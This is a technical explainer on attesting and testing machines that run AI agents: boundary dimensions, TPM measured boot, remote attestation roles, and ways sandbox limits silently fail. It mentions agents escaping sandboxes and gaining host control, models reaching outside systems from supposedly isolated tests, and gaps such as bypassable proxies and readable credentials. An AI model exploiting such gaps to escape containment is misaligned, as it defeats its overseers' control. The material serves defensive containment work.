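# Node attestation for AI agent hosts: proving that a machine enforces the boundary a run requires

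## What it means to attest a machine that runs AI agents

Node attestation is a way to check remotely what hardware a computer has and what software it is running. It relies on signed measurements that an intruder on the computer, and in the stronger forms even its administrator, cannot easily fake. The general technique, remote attestation, predates AI agents. Companies use it to keep compromised laptops off their networks, and owners of confidential data use it to decide which machines may receive the data. For AI agents, it helps determine, before an agent starts work, whether a particular machine will hold the agent to the limits its task requires.

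Here, an agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and call other services. A run is one execution of an agent, with its code, inputs, tools and time limit. A program called the scheduler assigns each run to a node, which is a physical or virtual machine. The node operator is whoever administers the node, and so can change its software or physically access its hardware. The boundary of a run is the set of limits that must hold whatever the agent tries. These limits cover files, network, kernel access, credentials, resources and lifetime.

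In a constructed example, run R is a coding agent that may read one repository, write to one scratch directory and reach two named hosts on the network. It must not share an operating-system kernel with the node or hold standing credentials, and it must be gone after 30 minutes, leaving nothing behind. The scheduler has three free nodes. Node A runs agents in ordinary containers, which separate programs from one another but leave them all on the host's kernel. Node B gives each run a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and has a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip that accumulates measurements and signs statements of them. The organisation that owns run R operates both A and B. An outside company operates node C, which offers confidential VMs, virtual machines whose memory the processor protects from the host's software. The scheduler's inventory lists all three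 nodes as "sandboxed".

Commercial platforms already offer such mixtures. According to Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026), the infrastructure company Spectro Cloud lets customers choose the isolation for each type of agent, from microVMs to standard containers "where the risk profile allows it". Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes a platform from the chipmaker in which one software layer both places agents on machines and enforces limits on their access to files, networks and processes. In a fleet like that, two neighbouring machines can both be "sandboxed", but the scheduler can infer almost nothing from that about whether either of them suits run R.

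### Why a self-report is not enough

In July 2026 two AI developers disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' real systems from test environments the developers had believed were isolated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left test machines with live internet access without the company or its testing partner knowing. OpenAI (2026) had run its tests in what it called a "highly isolated environment", but its models still reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

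According to the developers, the trouble began because the people responsible were wrong about a machine, not because anyone lied about the environments. A label such as "no internet access" records what somebody intended when they set the machine up, and it stays in the inventory even if the firewall's behaviour later changes. In *Remote Attestation*, Wisehart (2026) makes a similar complaint about server fleets in general, that most organisations trust a host heavily once they have provisioned it and keep it in the trusted group regardless of what has happened to it since.

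Asking the node for a fresh answer is of limited help, because the answer comes from the software in doubt. If that software reads the label from a configuration file, the scheduler learns only what is in the file. If an intruder has replaced the software, it can report whatever the intruder chooses. The scheduler needs a report that does not pass through the suspect software, or that passes through it only after something else has recorded what that software was.

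### Measurements, quotes and the trusted computing base

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken before the machine uses it. The hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If the firmware records the bootloader's hash before starting the bootloader, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel, a tampered kernel's hash will be on record before any of its code runs.

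Any machine could copy the right measurements and send them, so the measurements are signed by a key held in hardware. The signed statement is called a quote, though some vendors call it a report. Evidence is the quote plus the logs and certificates needed to check it. The logs list what produced each measurement, and the certificates tie the signing key to a genuine chip. The checker compares the evidence with reference values, which are measurements that someone approved in advance.

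A match identifies software but does not show what that software prevents. If the kernel and the sandbox configuration on node B match their reference values, the owner of run R knows that B started from exactly those files. Somebody must have established separately that those files confine an agent to two network destinations, by reading the configuration or by testing it.

The value of a match also depends on how much of the machine it covers. Each claim has its own trusted computing base (TCB), which consists of all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the claim relies on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. For example, the claim may be that the agent in run R cannot read the files of other runs. On node A, the agent makes requests directly to the host's kernel, so the kernel is in the TCB,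 and a bug in any part of it that the agent can reach may defeat the claim. On node B, the agent has its own guest kernel and could take it over completely without gaining access to other runs' files. The TCB there consists of the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the host's kernel and firmware beneath it, and the processor, but the agent can reach the host's kernel only through the narrower interface that the hypervisor leaves open.

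A small TCB has fewer places for a fatal bug and less to inspect. The TCB also matters for attestation, because evidence that covers the kernel but omits the component that filters network traffic reveals a good deal about node B but very little about whether run R can reach a third host.

### The roles in remote attestation

The usual vocabulary for the roles in attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols, published it in 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document. The document defines roles without specifying which products fill them, so one machine can fill several roles and several machines can share one.

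The attester is the node, or the part of it that produces evidence about the node. Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into an attesting environment, which takes and signs the measurements, and a target environment, which is measured. They require isolation between the two because software that could alter its own measurements or use the signing key could forge evidence about itself. On a node that runs agents, this means, among other things, that nothing inside a run may access the component that produces evidence about the sandbox.

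The verifier is a service that checks evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on that result, and is usually the scheduler or a service that hands out credentials. The roles are separate because, according to a 2026 draft among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, evidence can be so complex that it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise it. A verifier lets a scheduler with nodes from four manufacturers trust one signing key and read one format, instead of having to understand four quote formats and keep up with each manufacturer's firmware releases.

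An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce truthful evidence. The endorsement is usually a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the chip. The verifier stores the manufacturer's own key as a trust anchor, a key it accepts without further proof, and uses it to check the certificates below it in the chain. A separate role, the reference value provider, supplies the reference values. This is usually the vendor for a processor's firmware, and it can be the owner of run R for a machine image that the owner built.

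An endorsement shows that a chip is genuine, but anyone can buy a genuine chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that wants only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer. Likewise, if a node's location or ownership matters to a run, the verifier must know that machine's key, or the organisation must act as endorser for its own machines and accept no others.

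This arrangement has two policies, with different owners. The verifier applies one to the evidence to decide which firmware versions, kernels and configurations are acceptable. This policy can require a single reference value, membership of an approved set, or a range, such as any version from a given one upward. The relying party applies the other policy to the verifier's result to decide whether a node in that condition is good enough for the action at hand. The separation is useful because node A might pass the verifier's policy as a well-kept container host running exactly the software it should, and still be the wrong place for run R, which is not allowed to share a kernel. A bare "pass" would hide this from the scheduler. To compare a node with a boundary, the scheduler needs the richer set of claims that Birkholz and colleagues also allow a result to carry. Their default is that the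 relying party does not believe the attester is compliant until an authentic and sufficient result arrives.

Industry groups are now building on these roles for agents. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over TRACE, an open specification that the security company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. TRACE uses the IETF architecture, among other standards, to bind the runtime environment, the software, the policies and the agent's use of tools into one signed record. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which indicates interest but doesn't show how many schedulers refuse a node based on such a record.

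### Two ways to carry the result

Evidence has to travel from the node to the verifier, and a result has to reach the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes.

In the passport model, node B sends its evidence to the verifier, which appraises it and returns a signed attestation result. B keeps the result without interpreting it and presents it to the scheduler, as a traveller presents a passport at a border. The scheduler checks the verifier's signature and applies its own policy. B can show the same result to other relying parties, such as the service that issues access tokens for the repository. The procedure fails if the verifier rejects the evidence, the relying party finds an authentic result insufficient, or the node cannot reach the verifier.

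In the background-check model, the relying party, here the scheduler, contacts the verifier itself, like an employer who contacts an applicant's former employers. Node B gives its evidence to the scheduler, which forwards it to the verifier without reading it. The verifier returns the result directly to the scheduler, which then applies its policy.

The choice between a passport and a background check depends mostly on timing and on who sees the evidence. A passport lets the scheduler decide without waiting for the verifier, and one appraisal can serve many decisions. But the node may have rebooted into different software since the verifier issued the result, and the result will look the same. With a background check, the verifier appraises the node as part of each decision, so every placement depends on the verifier being up. The raw evidence also passes through the relying party, and it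 can include exact firmware versions, which would help an attacker choose a method.

Someone has to establish that the evidence is fresh. The usual method is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the checker sends and the attester signs along with its measurements. A correct signature proves that the attester signed after the checker chose the number, but not that the measurements are recent, because a node that booted three weeks ago can sign three-week-old measurements with today's nonce. Signed timestamps are an alternative where the attester has a trustworthy clock, which many protected environments lack. In a third method, a central service broadcasts identifiers for successive periods, and the attester includes them in its evidence. All three methods leave a gap, since the node's state can change immediately after it signs, and the relying party can only decide how long a gap to tolerate.

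For run R, a background check at placement seems the better fit, because a short delay matters little in a 30-minute run. The scheduler can also combine the two models by returning the result to node B, which then presents it to the credential service, as in the passport model.

### Three ways for a node to fall short

The evidence a relying party should ask for depends on what it thinks may have gone wrong, because strong evidence against one problem can be worthless against another.

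The node operator may be honest but have misconfigured the node, as in Anthropic's disclosure. Nobody is trying to deceive, so the relying party needs to compare the machine's actual settings with the intended ones, and does not need a signature that could withstand an attack. Measuring the configuration allows this comparison, provided that the faulty setting is among the things measured. If the open path runs through a router that nobody measured, the node's quote will still pass verification. The operator may also have made the mistake before recording the reference values, in which case every later check will accept the faulty setting as correct. The remedy is a probe test, which attempts from inside the sandbox to do what the boundary forbids, to see whether anything stops it. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths before the evaluations began among the measures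 that would have helped surface the problem sooner.

An attacker may also have broken into an honest operator's node. The attacker can then make the settings look right and forge the result of a probe test that runs on the compromised software. The relying party therefore needs measurements taken before the attacker's code could interfere, and a signature from a key that the attacker cannot extract or misuse. A TPM helps provide both. Wisehart argues that a fresh boot either brings the host into a trusted state or breaks trust in it, and that measurement can expose even malicious drivers that carry a valid signature. The assurance is strongest just after a reboot, because an attacker who enters a running system may leave the boot measurements unchanged.

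A dishonest operator has administrator rights and physical access, chooses the hardware, and can take as long as necessary. The operator's own probe tests prove nothing, because the operator can run them on a machine that enforces the boundary and run the agent on another. Evidence has the same weakness unless it is bound to the environment that will execute the run. The signing key must be out of the operator's reach, the endorsement must come from a third party, and someone other than the operator must control the verifier and its reference values. Node C poses this problem for run R because an outside company operates the node. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the reverse case, in which a customer operates the machine and a model provider must decide, before the agent's first request, whether to release confidential model weights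 to it.

Evidence that addresses the most severe of these situations does not cover the others. For example, if someone mistypes the network rules in a confidential VM's image, the VM can still produce an unforgeable quote over that image, and the quote will only confirm that the wrong rules are in place.

### Two adversaries

Discussions of agent isolation often conflate two different threats. The agent may try to escape the sandbox, and the node operator may try to read the run's code, data or credentials from outside it, or to loosen the limits on the run.

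Products tend to protect against either the agent or the host's operator. A microVM puts a barrier between the agent and the host, but the host's operator can ordinarily read the microVM's memory. A confidential VM prevents the host's software from reading its memory, but this doesn't stop an agent inside the VM from connecting to a forbidden address. That still requires a traffic filter, and if the filter runs on the host, the operator can switch it off. Knowing that node C uses confidential computing therefore helps establish what its operator can do, but leaves most questions about the agent open. The owner of run R operates node B and has little reason to fear its own administrators, so the main concern there is the agent, along with any intruder.

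The two adversaries can become one if an agent escapes its sandbox and gains administrator rights on the node. The agent then has the operator's powers over whatever runs there next, so the node is compromised even if its operator is honest. NVIDIA's design addresses this case with a monitor on separate hardware. According to Help Net Security, the monitor watches the agent independently and can quarantine and stop it if it tries to cross its software boundary. Such a monitor is part of the TCB for any claim that relies on it, and it needs its own evidence.

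Whoever places run R first writes down its boundary, then collects evidence from the candidate nodes, checks it, and uses the evidence that passes to make a claim about each kind of limit. They then decide whether to admit the run and, if they do, run checks to keep the claims current while it lasts. They must also handle the harder case in which the operator may be lying.

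## Stating the boundary a run requires

A scheduler can only use a boundary if each part of it is a statement that could be shown to be false. "The agent in run R can connect to two named hosts on TCP port 443 and to nothing else" meets this requirement, since one successful connection to a third host would refute it. The inventory entry "sandboxed" does not help place run R, because no test could show that the entry is false for a given machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a scheme for comparing products that confine agents, starts from the same complaint about the word. One team uses it for a Docker container, another for a microVM, and a third for a read-only option on a mounted directory.

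A single component rarely enforces a whole boundary. A firewall restricts which hosts the agent can reach, but a separate control restricts which files it can read, and either can fail without the other failing. It therefore makes sense to divide the boundary by what enforces each part, which gives six dimensions: filesystem, network, kernel interface, credentials, resources and lifetime.

### The six dimensions

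The agent in run R may read one repository and write to one scratch directory. A mount policy can enforce this by setting which directories exist inside the sandbox and which are writable. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, can also enforce it by letting a process give up access to everything except a list of directories. Every process it later starts inherits the restriction. Salaün (2026) explains in the kernel documentation, *Landlock*, that a process can tighten these rules afterwards but never lift them. Putting the check in the agent's file-editing tool is weaker because a coding agent also runs scripts, and as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out, an application has no control over a subprocess once it has started one.

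An operating-system limit can still leave a gap inside the permitted directory. Coding tools often read settings from files in the workspace, and some of those files contain commands that the tool later runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's security testers therefore include a ban on writing to them among their mandatory controls. Most containers also have their own system directories that the agent can write to. The owner of run R may not mind those writes if the directories are destroyed afterwards, in which case the limit should be that the agent can change nothing outside the sandbox except the scratch directory.

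The network limit names hosts, and not every filter can match host names. Landlock's network rules work on port numbers, so they could restrict run R to port 443 but not to two hosts. A host firewall usually works on addresses, and the address behind a name can change. An egress proxy, a program that relays outbound connections, can compare the requested name with a list, but it enforces the limit only if programs cannot bypass it. In a weaker version, the sandbox has settings that point programs to the proxy, and any program can ignore them. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for sandboxing agents, gives each sandbox a private network whose only exit leads to the proxy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a process that ignores the settings can still reach only the proxy.

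Even if nobody can bypass the proxy, the agent can still send whatever it has read to a permitted host. It may also have access to tools, such as web search, that some model providers run on their own servers, where the node's network rules don't apply. *Isolation Levels*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, advises treating such a tool as network access. An owner who forgets this could limit run R to two hosts on the node while the agent reads the web through its model provider.

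The kernel limit concerns system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel to open files, start processes and so on. Either a microVM's guest kernel or gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel in its own process, can handle these calls in place of the node's kernel. A weaker limit only blocks a list of dangerous calls and passes the rest to the shared kernel. Whether gVisor satisfies run R depends on how the owner phrases the limit, because gVisor itself runs on the node's kernel and makes calls to it. If the limit is that no system call from the agent reaches the node's kernel directly, gVisor and the microVM both satisfy it. An owner who requires a hypervisor between the agent and the node has to state that instead.

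A standing credential is a key, password or token that works whether or not the run is in progress. A credential broker keeps such secrets outside the sandbox and either issues short-lived tokens in their place or adds the secret to approved requests as they leave. NVIDIA describes the second method for calls to the model. The agent sends its request to a local name, and OpenShell's gateway adds the provider's key on the host side. The weakest common arrangement puts the secret in an environment variable, where the agent can read it. *Research-Native by Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly better one in AFS, a platform for scientific agents. AFS gives the agent's commands the host's environment variables except those whose names mark them as credentials, so a token in a variable with any other name would get through.

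Run R may use up to 4 CPUs and 8 GiB of memory. On Linux, the kernel can enforce these limits with control groups (cgroups), which cap the resources a set of processes uses. A weaker requirement would only reserve those amounts when the scheduler chooses a node, without stopping the run from taking more. The effect of a memory cap also depends on what it counts. METR warns that for one kind of microVM on its platform, the cap covers the guest's memory plus the host's cache for the guest's disk, so heavy disk use can get the whole VM killed. Run R's boundary sets no limit on disk space, so a node could satisfy it and still let the agent fill the disk.

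The run must end after 30 minutes and leave nothing behind. A supervisor outside the sandbox must enforce this, because an agent may be able to stop a timer that runs beside it. The supervisor kills every process the run started, then deletes its files, network rules and tokens. Weaker supervisors kill the main process but miss its children, or keep the disk for the next run. Restarting a sandbox may not clear everything either. In OpenShell, network destinations that a person approved during a session persist through restarts until someone destroys the sandbox.

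### A record for each claim

A limit and a component are not yet enough for a decision, because the scheduler also has to know who could switch the component off and why anyone believes it works. An enforcement claim can carry all of this in a record of five fields. The format is a working device, made up like run R itself, and not a published standard. For the network on node B it might look like this:

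| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dimension | Network |
| Limit | Outbound TCP to two named hosts on port 443, nothing else |
| Enforcing component | Egress proxy on the host, outside the microVM |
| Who controls the component | The organisation that owns run R |
| How the claim is known | Tested: connections to a third host, and to port 80 on a permitted host, failed |

The entry for control would change if the proxy ran inside the microVM, because an agent that became the guest's administrator could reconfigure the proxy and so control its own limit. If the same proxy ran on node C's host, the outside company would control it.

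The last field takes one or more of three values. A claim is "declared" if someone has configured or written down the limit but nobody has checked it. It is "tested" if a probe test on that node failed to break the limit. It is "attested" if a verifier has checked signed evidence that the component and its configuration match their reference values. A list of hashes does not include hosts or ports, so how the evidence supports a claim must be established separately.

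Tests and attestation catch different errors, so the three values are not a ranking with "attested" at the top. Kubernetes (2021), the project behind a widely used system for running containers across many machines, built a tool that applies network policies to a standard set of containers and displays which connections succeed. The tool exposed a bug in one network plugin. Certain policies altered the plugin's internal state, and it kept blocking legitimate traffic even after every policy had been deleted. Attestation would have missed this bug, or one that allowed too much traffic, because the faulty code was in the genuine release.

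A probe test covers only what was tried on one machine at one moment, and it can miss tampering that measurements expose.

Probes can also raise false alarms. According to METR, some interfaces that ordinary containers lock down appear open inside gVisor. For example, the agent can write to a file that sends commands to the kernel on a normal Linux system. gVisor only imitates that file, so nothing written there reaches the host. METR therefore advises judging an escape test by whether the agent reached the host rather than whether a dangerous-looking interface is visible.

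### Every dimension has to pass

A node qualifies for a run only if it meets the run's requirement in each of the six dimensions. For each dimension *d*, let *R(d)* be everything the run's boundary permits the agent to do, and *N(d)* everything the node actually lets it do. The node is restrictive enough only if *N(d)* ⊆ *R(d)* for every *d*. A node that permits nothing would pass this test, so the scheduler must separately confirm that the run can do its work, which for run R includes reaching its two hosts.

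The requirement also covers the last two fields of the record. Suppose the owner of run R accepts a tested claim if the owner's organisation controls the component, but wants the claim attested as well if anyone else controls it. The three nodes then compare as follows, using invented but plausible entries.

| Dimension | Run R requires | Node A | Node B | Node C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Read one repository, write one scratch directory | Met: mount policy, tested | Met: mount policy, tested | Open: mount policy in the VM image, declared |
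| Network | Two named hosts, port 443 only | Met: egress proxy, tested | Met: egress proxy, tested | Open: filter on the outside company's host, declared |
| Kernel interface | No system call from the agent reaches the node's kernel directly | Not met: containers use the node's kernel | Met: guest kernel, tested | Open: guest kernel, declared |
| Credentials | No standing credentials | Met: owner's broker, tested | Met: owner's broker, tested | Met: owner's broker, tested |
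| Resources | 4 CPUs, 8 GiB | Met: cgroups, tested | Met: VM size and cgroups, tested | Open: VM size, declared |
| Lifetime | 30 minutes, nothing left behind | Met: supervisor, tested | Met: supervisor, tested | Open: teardown by the outside company, declared |
| Result | All six | Does not qualify | Qualifies | Does not qualify yet |

Node A meets five of the six requirements, but an agent that exploits a bug in its kernel can take over the node, including the mount policy, proxy and cgroups that A relies on to meet those five. An average score would not reflect this weakness and would make A look nearly as good as node B.

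Node B qualifies because of tests whose results an intruder on the host could forge. If the owner wants protection against such forgery, the requirement becomes "tested and attested" for the components on B, and B no longer qualifies until a verifier has checked the evidence from its TPM. For node C, a quote from the confidential VM could settle the entries for components inside the VM, but not the network entry, because the filter is outside the VM.

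Each run has its own boundary requirement, so a node may meet one run's requirement but not another's. NVIDIA's guidance for coding assistants on developers' machines requires three controls: a limit on outbound connections, a ban on writing outside the workspace, and a ban on writing to configuration files. It only recommends using a separate kernel, injecting secrets and managing the sandbox's lifetime. Node A might well meet the mandatory requirements in that guidance.

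### Isolation levels in METR's Hawk

Hawk, the platform METR uses to run its evaluations, offers two levels of isolation, for example. At "standard", the default unless the installation's operator changes it, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container on the node's kernel, and the task sets its own network access. At "strict", the sandbox runs without privileges and can reach only what the person launching the evaluation has allowed. It also runs on a hardened runtime, which keeps the agent's system calls away from the node's kernel.

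The choice of runtime is partly independent of the level. Besides ordinary containers, Hawk supports gVisor and two kinds of microVM, one on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor and one built with the open-source Kata Containers. A user can name gVisor or a microVM at the standard level to get the kernel boundary alone. This tightens one of the six dimensions and leaves the others unchanged, so the containers keep their privileges and the task keeps control of its network.

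A run at strict won't start if any of strict's controls can't be applied, and the error names the setting at fault. If the installation has no hardened runtime, Hawk refuses the run rather than starting a weaker sandbox. METR therefore tells users that if a small trial run starts at strict, all of strict's controls are in place.

GPUs are an exception because none of the hardened runtimes can pass one through to the sandbox. Strict rejects a container that requests a GPU unless the user sets an option to allow it. With the option set, that container runs on the node's own kernel, and the administrator account inside it keeps six of its usual powers. The rest of strict, including the network limits, still applies to it, and any other containers in the sandbox keep their hardened runtime. For GPU tasks that also run untrusted code, METR suggests either compensating with measures such as cutting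 off the internet or requiring human approval, or using dedicated machines. Compensating this way can be reasonable, but it amounts to choosing a different boundary. If a run requires a separate kernel, a container with the GPU option set does not qualify, even with strict network limits.

Strict also wouldn't match run R without adjustment. It makes a host that the user names reachable on port 80 as well as port 443. The user can grant an address with a single port instead of a name, but only after explicitly choosing the Nitro runtime. Strict also leaves the container's main filesystem writable by default. An option makes it read-only, but the task then needs separate scratch volumes, on storage that Hawk doesn't install. Strict normally uses Nitro microVMs, but a sandbox with such volumes runs on gVisor, so making the filesystem read-only also changes the isolation between the agent and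 the node's kernel. Hawk logs the reason for the switch. If the user has explicitly chosen Nitro, Hawk refuses the combination.

The refusals protect against mistakes better than against hostile software. A program called the runner sets up an evaluation's sandboxes, and METR assumes that code supplied with a task could take over the runner and bypass all its checks. The cluster's central interface therefore also rejects containers with forbidden privileges, no matter who submits them. But this second check does not require containers to use a particular runtime, and a runner with enough permissions can still rewrite the network policies. A claim record for Hawk's network limit would have to list the runner as one of the things that control the component.

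### Layers and scores in the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* divides sandboxing into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, filesystem, network, credentials, action governance, and observability and audit. The first five correspond to dimensions of a boundary, with compute isolation corresponding to the kernel interface. Lifetime has no layer, although the taxonomy lists persistence as a threat. Action governance covers destructive operations, such as deleting cloud resources through a permitted service. For run R, the owner would express a restriction on these operations as a tighter network limit that covers request types as well as hosts, or as a token with narrow permissions. Observability doesn't limit the run, but it is needed to detect when a limit has stopped working.

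The taxonomy scores each product from 0 to 4 on how hard each layer is to bypass. A score of 1 means that a process can ignore the control, 2 means that software enforces it, 3 means that the kernel enforces it, and 4 means that the thing to attack does not exist. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how fine-grained the control is. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in microVMs, scores 4 for compute isolation but 1 for credentials, because its secrets are environment variables that the agent can read. The taxonomy calls the combination of a strong VM, an open network and raw credentials a false sense of security. An agent that follows a malicious instruction in a web page can read the token and send it over the network without attacking the VM.

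The taxonomy scores a combination of products by taking the higher score in each layer, and it never moves points between layers, which agrees with the matching rule. The combined score may still be too high, because two products achieve the higher score in a layer only if all of the agent's activity in that layer passes through the stronger product.

The scores are useful for choosing products but less useful for placing a run, because they describe a product as designed and not a node as configured. A 3 for network strength doesn't show which hosts are on the allowlist, who can edit it, or whether anyone has tried to connect to a host that isn't on it. The scores are also provisional, since the author marks version 1.0 as pending community review.

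### Silent downgrades

A declared limit can also be wrong from the start of a run, because some components start even though they enforce less than their configuration requests. An inventory built from the configuration will not show the difference.

Landlock can, by design, apply fewer restrictions than a program requests. The documentation of October 2026 describes twelve versions of its interface, and each kernel supports only those up to a certain point. Developers can't know in advance which kernel their program will run on, so Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which the program checks which Landlock version the kernel supports, removes any unsupported restrictions from its request, and applies the rest. If the kernel has no Landlock at all, the sample code prints a message and continues.

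Suppose a sandbox program for run R uses Landlock to make the repository read-only and to allow outbound TCP connections only on port 443. On a kernel that supports only Landlock version 2, the sandbox program drops two of its restrictions but still reports success. Landlock could not prevent a process from truncating files until version 3, so the agent can empty a repository file if its user account has write permission. Landlock could not restrict TCP until version 4, so it leaves every port open. It could not restrict UDP traffic until version 10.

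Salaün argues that an application should protect its user as far as the kernel allows. This suits a program that will run on whatever machine its user owns. A scheduler with three nodes to choose from is better off with a refusal, because it can send run R to another node.

OpenShell lets the author of a policy choose between the two behaviours. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* documents a setting that governs what happens when Landlock fails:

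| Situation | `best_effort` (the default) | `hard_requirement` |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel does not offer Landlock | Warns and continues without it | Aborts startup |
| One listed path is inaccessible | Skips that path and applies the other rules | Aborts startup |
| All listed paths are inaccessible | Warns and continues without Landlock | Aborts startup |

NVIDIA's policy reference describes the default as appropriate for most deployments, while its security guide recommends the default for development and the stricter setting wherever a gap in filesystem isolation is unacceptable. OpenShell logs the downgrade as a high-severity finding, but that only helps if the scheduler or a person reads the log before the agent starts work. The documented cases also don't include a kernel with an older version of Landlock. An owner who depends on a particular restriction should compare the Landlock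 version number that OpenShell reports at startup with the version that introduced the restriction.

Kubernetes can accept a network limit without enforcing it. A user restricts the network access of a pod, which is one or more containers that run together, by creating an object called a NetworkPolicy. Kubernetes stores the object but leaves enforcement to a separate network plugin. *Network Policies*, in the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, warns that the object has no effect if the plugin does not implement it. Pods may make any outbound connection by default, so a pod can still do so under a policy that denies everything if the plugin does not enforce it. Users can easily run into this problem because the default installation of minikube, a small version of Kubernetes for trying things out, does not support these policies, according to minikube's *Network Policy*.

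Even with a plugin that implements NetworkPolicy, a pod may run unprotected for a while if it starts before the plugin has processed a new policy. Kubernetes offers no way to find out through its interface when the policy takes effect. A pod can also always exchange traffic with the node it runs on, whatever address ranges the policy lists. If node A relied on a NetworkPolicy, the agent in run R might therefore reach any service that listens on the node.

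A probe test immediately exposes an ignored policy, because the forbidden connection succeeds. The test has to run in the same pod as the agent, shortly before the agent starts. Kubernetes init containers can do this, because they run to completion before a pod's main containers start and are subject to the same network policies. The Kubernetes documentation suggests using an init container to wait until a required host becomes reachable. An init container could also make the pod wait until a forbidden host becomes unreachable.

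AFS builds such probes into its startup. As Wang and colleagues describe it, every command from the model passes through one function, which hands it to an isolation mechanism suited to the operating system. Before relying on a mechanism, AFS attempts a write and a network connection and notes the results. On macOS, the available mechanism provides the write boundary, network denial and a time limit, but doesn't cap memory or the number of processes. If AFS can't establish the write boundary, it doesn't start. It can start with other gaps, but once per run it writes an enforcement record that lists the mechanism, the policy, what was enforced, and what is missing for attended and for unattended operation. Whoever deploys the platform decides whether a gap blocks unattended operation.

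This record is close to a set of claim records, and it improves on a list of settings because it explicitly lists what is missing. However, it has no entry for who controls each component. AFS also writes it into the run's own transcript without a hardware signature, so it is only as trustworthy as the host that produced it. A failure to write the record does not stop the command, so a run with no record in its transcript may have had every limit in force or almost none.

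## Evidence from a host's boot measurements

Probe tests indicated that node B met run R's requirements, but an intruder who controls the host could forge their results. The TPM on node B makes forgery harder because it holds a record of the boot that software on the host can add to but cannot edit.

The record begins at power-on, when a small, fixed part of the firmware called the core root of trust for measurement hashes the rest of the firmware and sends the hash to the TPM. Each stage then measures the next before starting it. The bootloader measures the kernel and the kernel's startup files and arguments. Engineers call this procedure measured boot.

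Measured boot records each component's hash in the TPM but does not stop any component from running. Secure Boot, a separate firmware feature, checks each component's signature and refuses to start one that fails. *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, explains why signatures are not enough. An attacker can install an old bootloader with a known vulnerability, and the firmware will accept it because an authorised vendor once signed it. Vendors cannot easily revoke the signing key, since many machines would then fail to boot. Measured boot still records the old bootloader's hash, so a verifier can detect that it is no longer on the approved list.

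### Extending a register

The TPM has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs) for these hashes. Software cannot write to a register directly. It can only ask the TPM to extend it, an operation that Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, a study of how operating systems use the TPM, describe as hashing the register's old value together with the new measurement. With SHA-256 as the hash function, this is

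new = SHA-256(old || measurement)

where || joins the two values end to end. The boot registers return to their starting values only when the machine restarts.

A SHA-256 value has 64 hexadecimal digits, so this example uses a toy function with two-digit values to make the arithmetic easier to follow. The function joins the register's old value and the new measurement into a four-digit number and takes the remainder after division by 89. Suppose node B records three measurements in one register: the hashes of its bootloader (93), its kernel (41) and its approved kernel arguments (27).

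| Step | Measurement | Old value joined to measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | | | 00 |
| Bootloader | 93 | 0093 | 04 |
| Kernel | 41 | 0441 | 85 |
| Approved arguments | 27 | 8527 | 72 |
| Changed arguments instead | 64 | 8564 | 20 |

In the last row, an intruder has removed Landlock from one kernel argument, the list of security modules that the kernel starts. Any sandbox that relies on Landlock therefore loses its file restrictions. The edited text hashes to 64, and the register ends at 20 instead of 72. The final value also depends on the order of the measurements. If the kernel's hash had arrived before the bootloader's, the register would have ended at 48.

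The intruder can still extend the register. With the toy function, this can hide the change, because extending 20 with 30 gives 72 again. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that would return the register to the approved value.

The TPM accepts whatever measurements it receives. According to Keylime's documentation, it neither checks that a measurement describes what happened nor authenticates the program that sent it. A malicious bootloader could report the hash of a clean kernel and start a different one, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the firmware recorded before starting it. The verifier therefore has to approve each stage before relying on anything that stage recorded. Nothing earlier measures the firmware's first code, so the verifier has to trust that code without such a measurement.

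In practice the measurements go to several registers. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* gives the standard uses of registers 0 to 7, and TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* describes what GRUB, a common Linux bootloader, adds. On a Linux host like node B, the most relevant ones are:

| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Firmware code and the platform's configuration |
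| 2 and 3 | Additional firmware drivers and their configuration |
| 4 and 5 | The boot manager and its configuration, including the partition table |
| 7 | The Secure Boot policy |
| 8 | GRUB's commands and the kernel's arguments |
| 9 | Startup files, including the kernel's initial filesystem |
| 10 | Files that the running kernel measures |

### The event log

If a verifier expects 72 and receives 20, it can tell that something changed but not what. The host therefore keeps an event log, which lists each measurement with its register and a description. The TPM has too little memory for the log, so the host stores it in ordinary memory or files, where an intruder with administrator rights can edit it.

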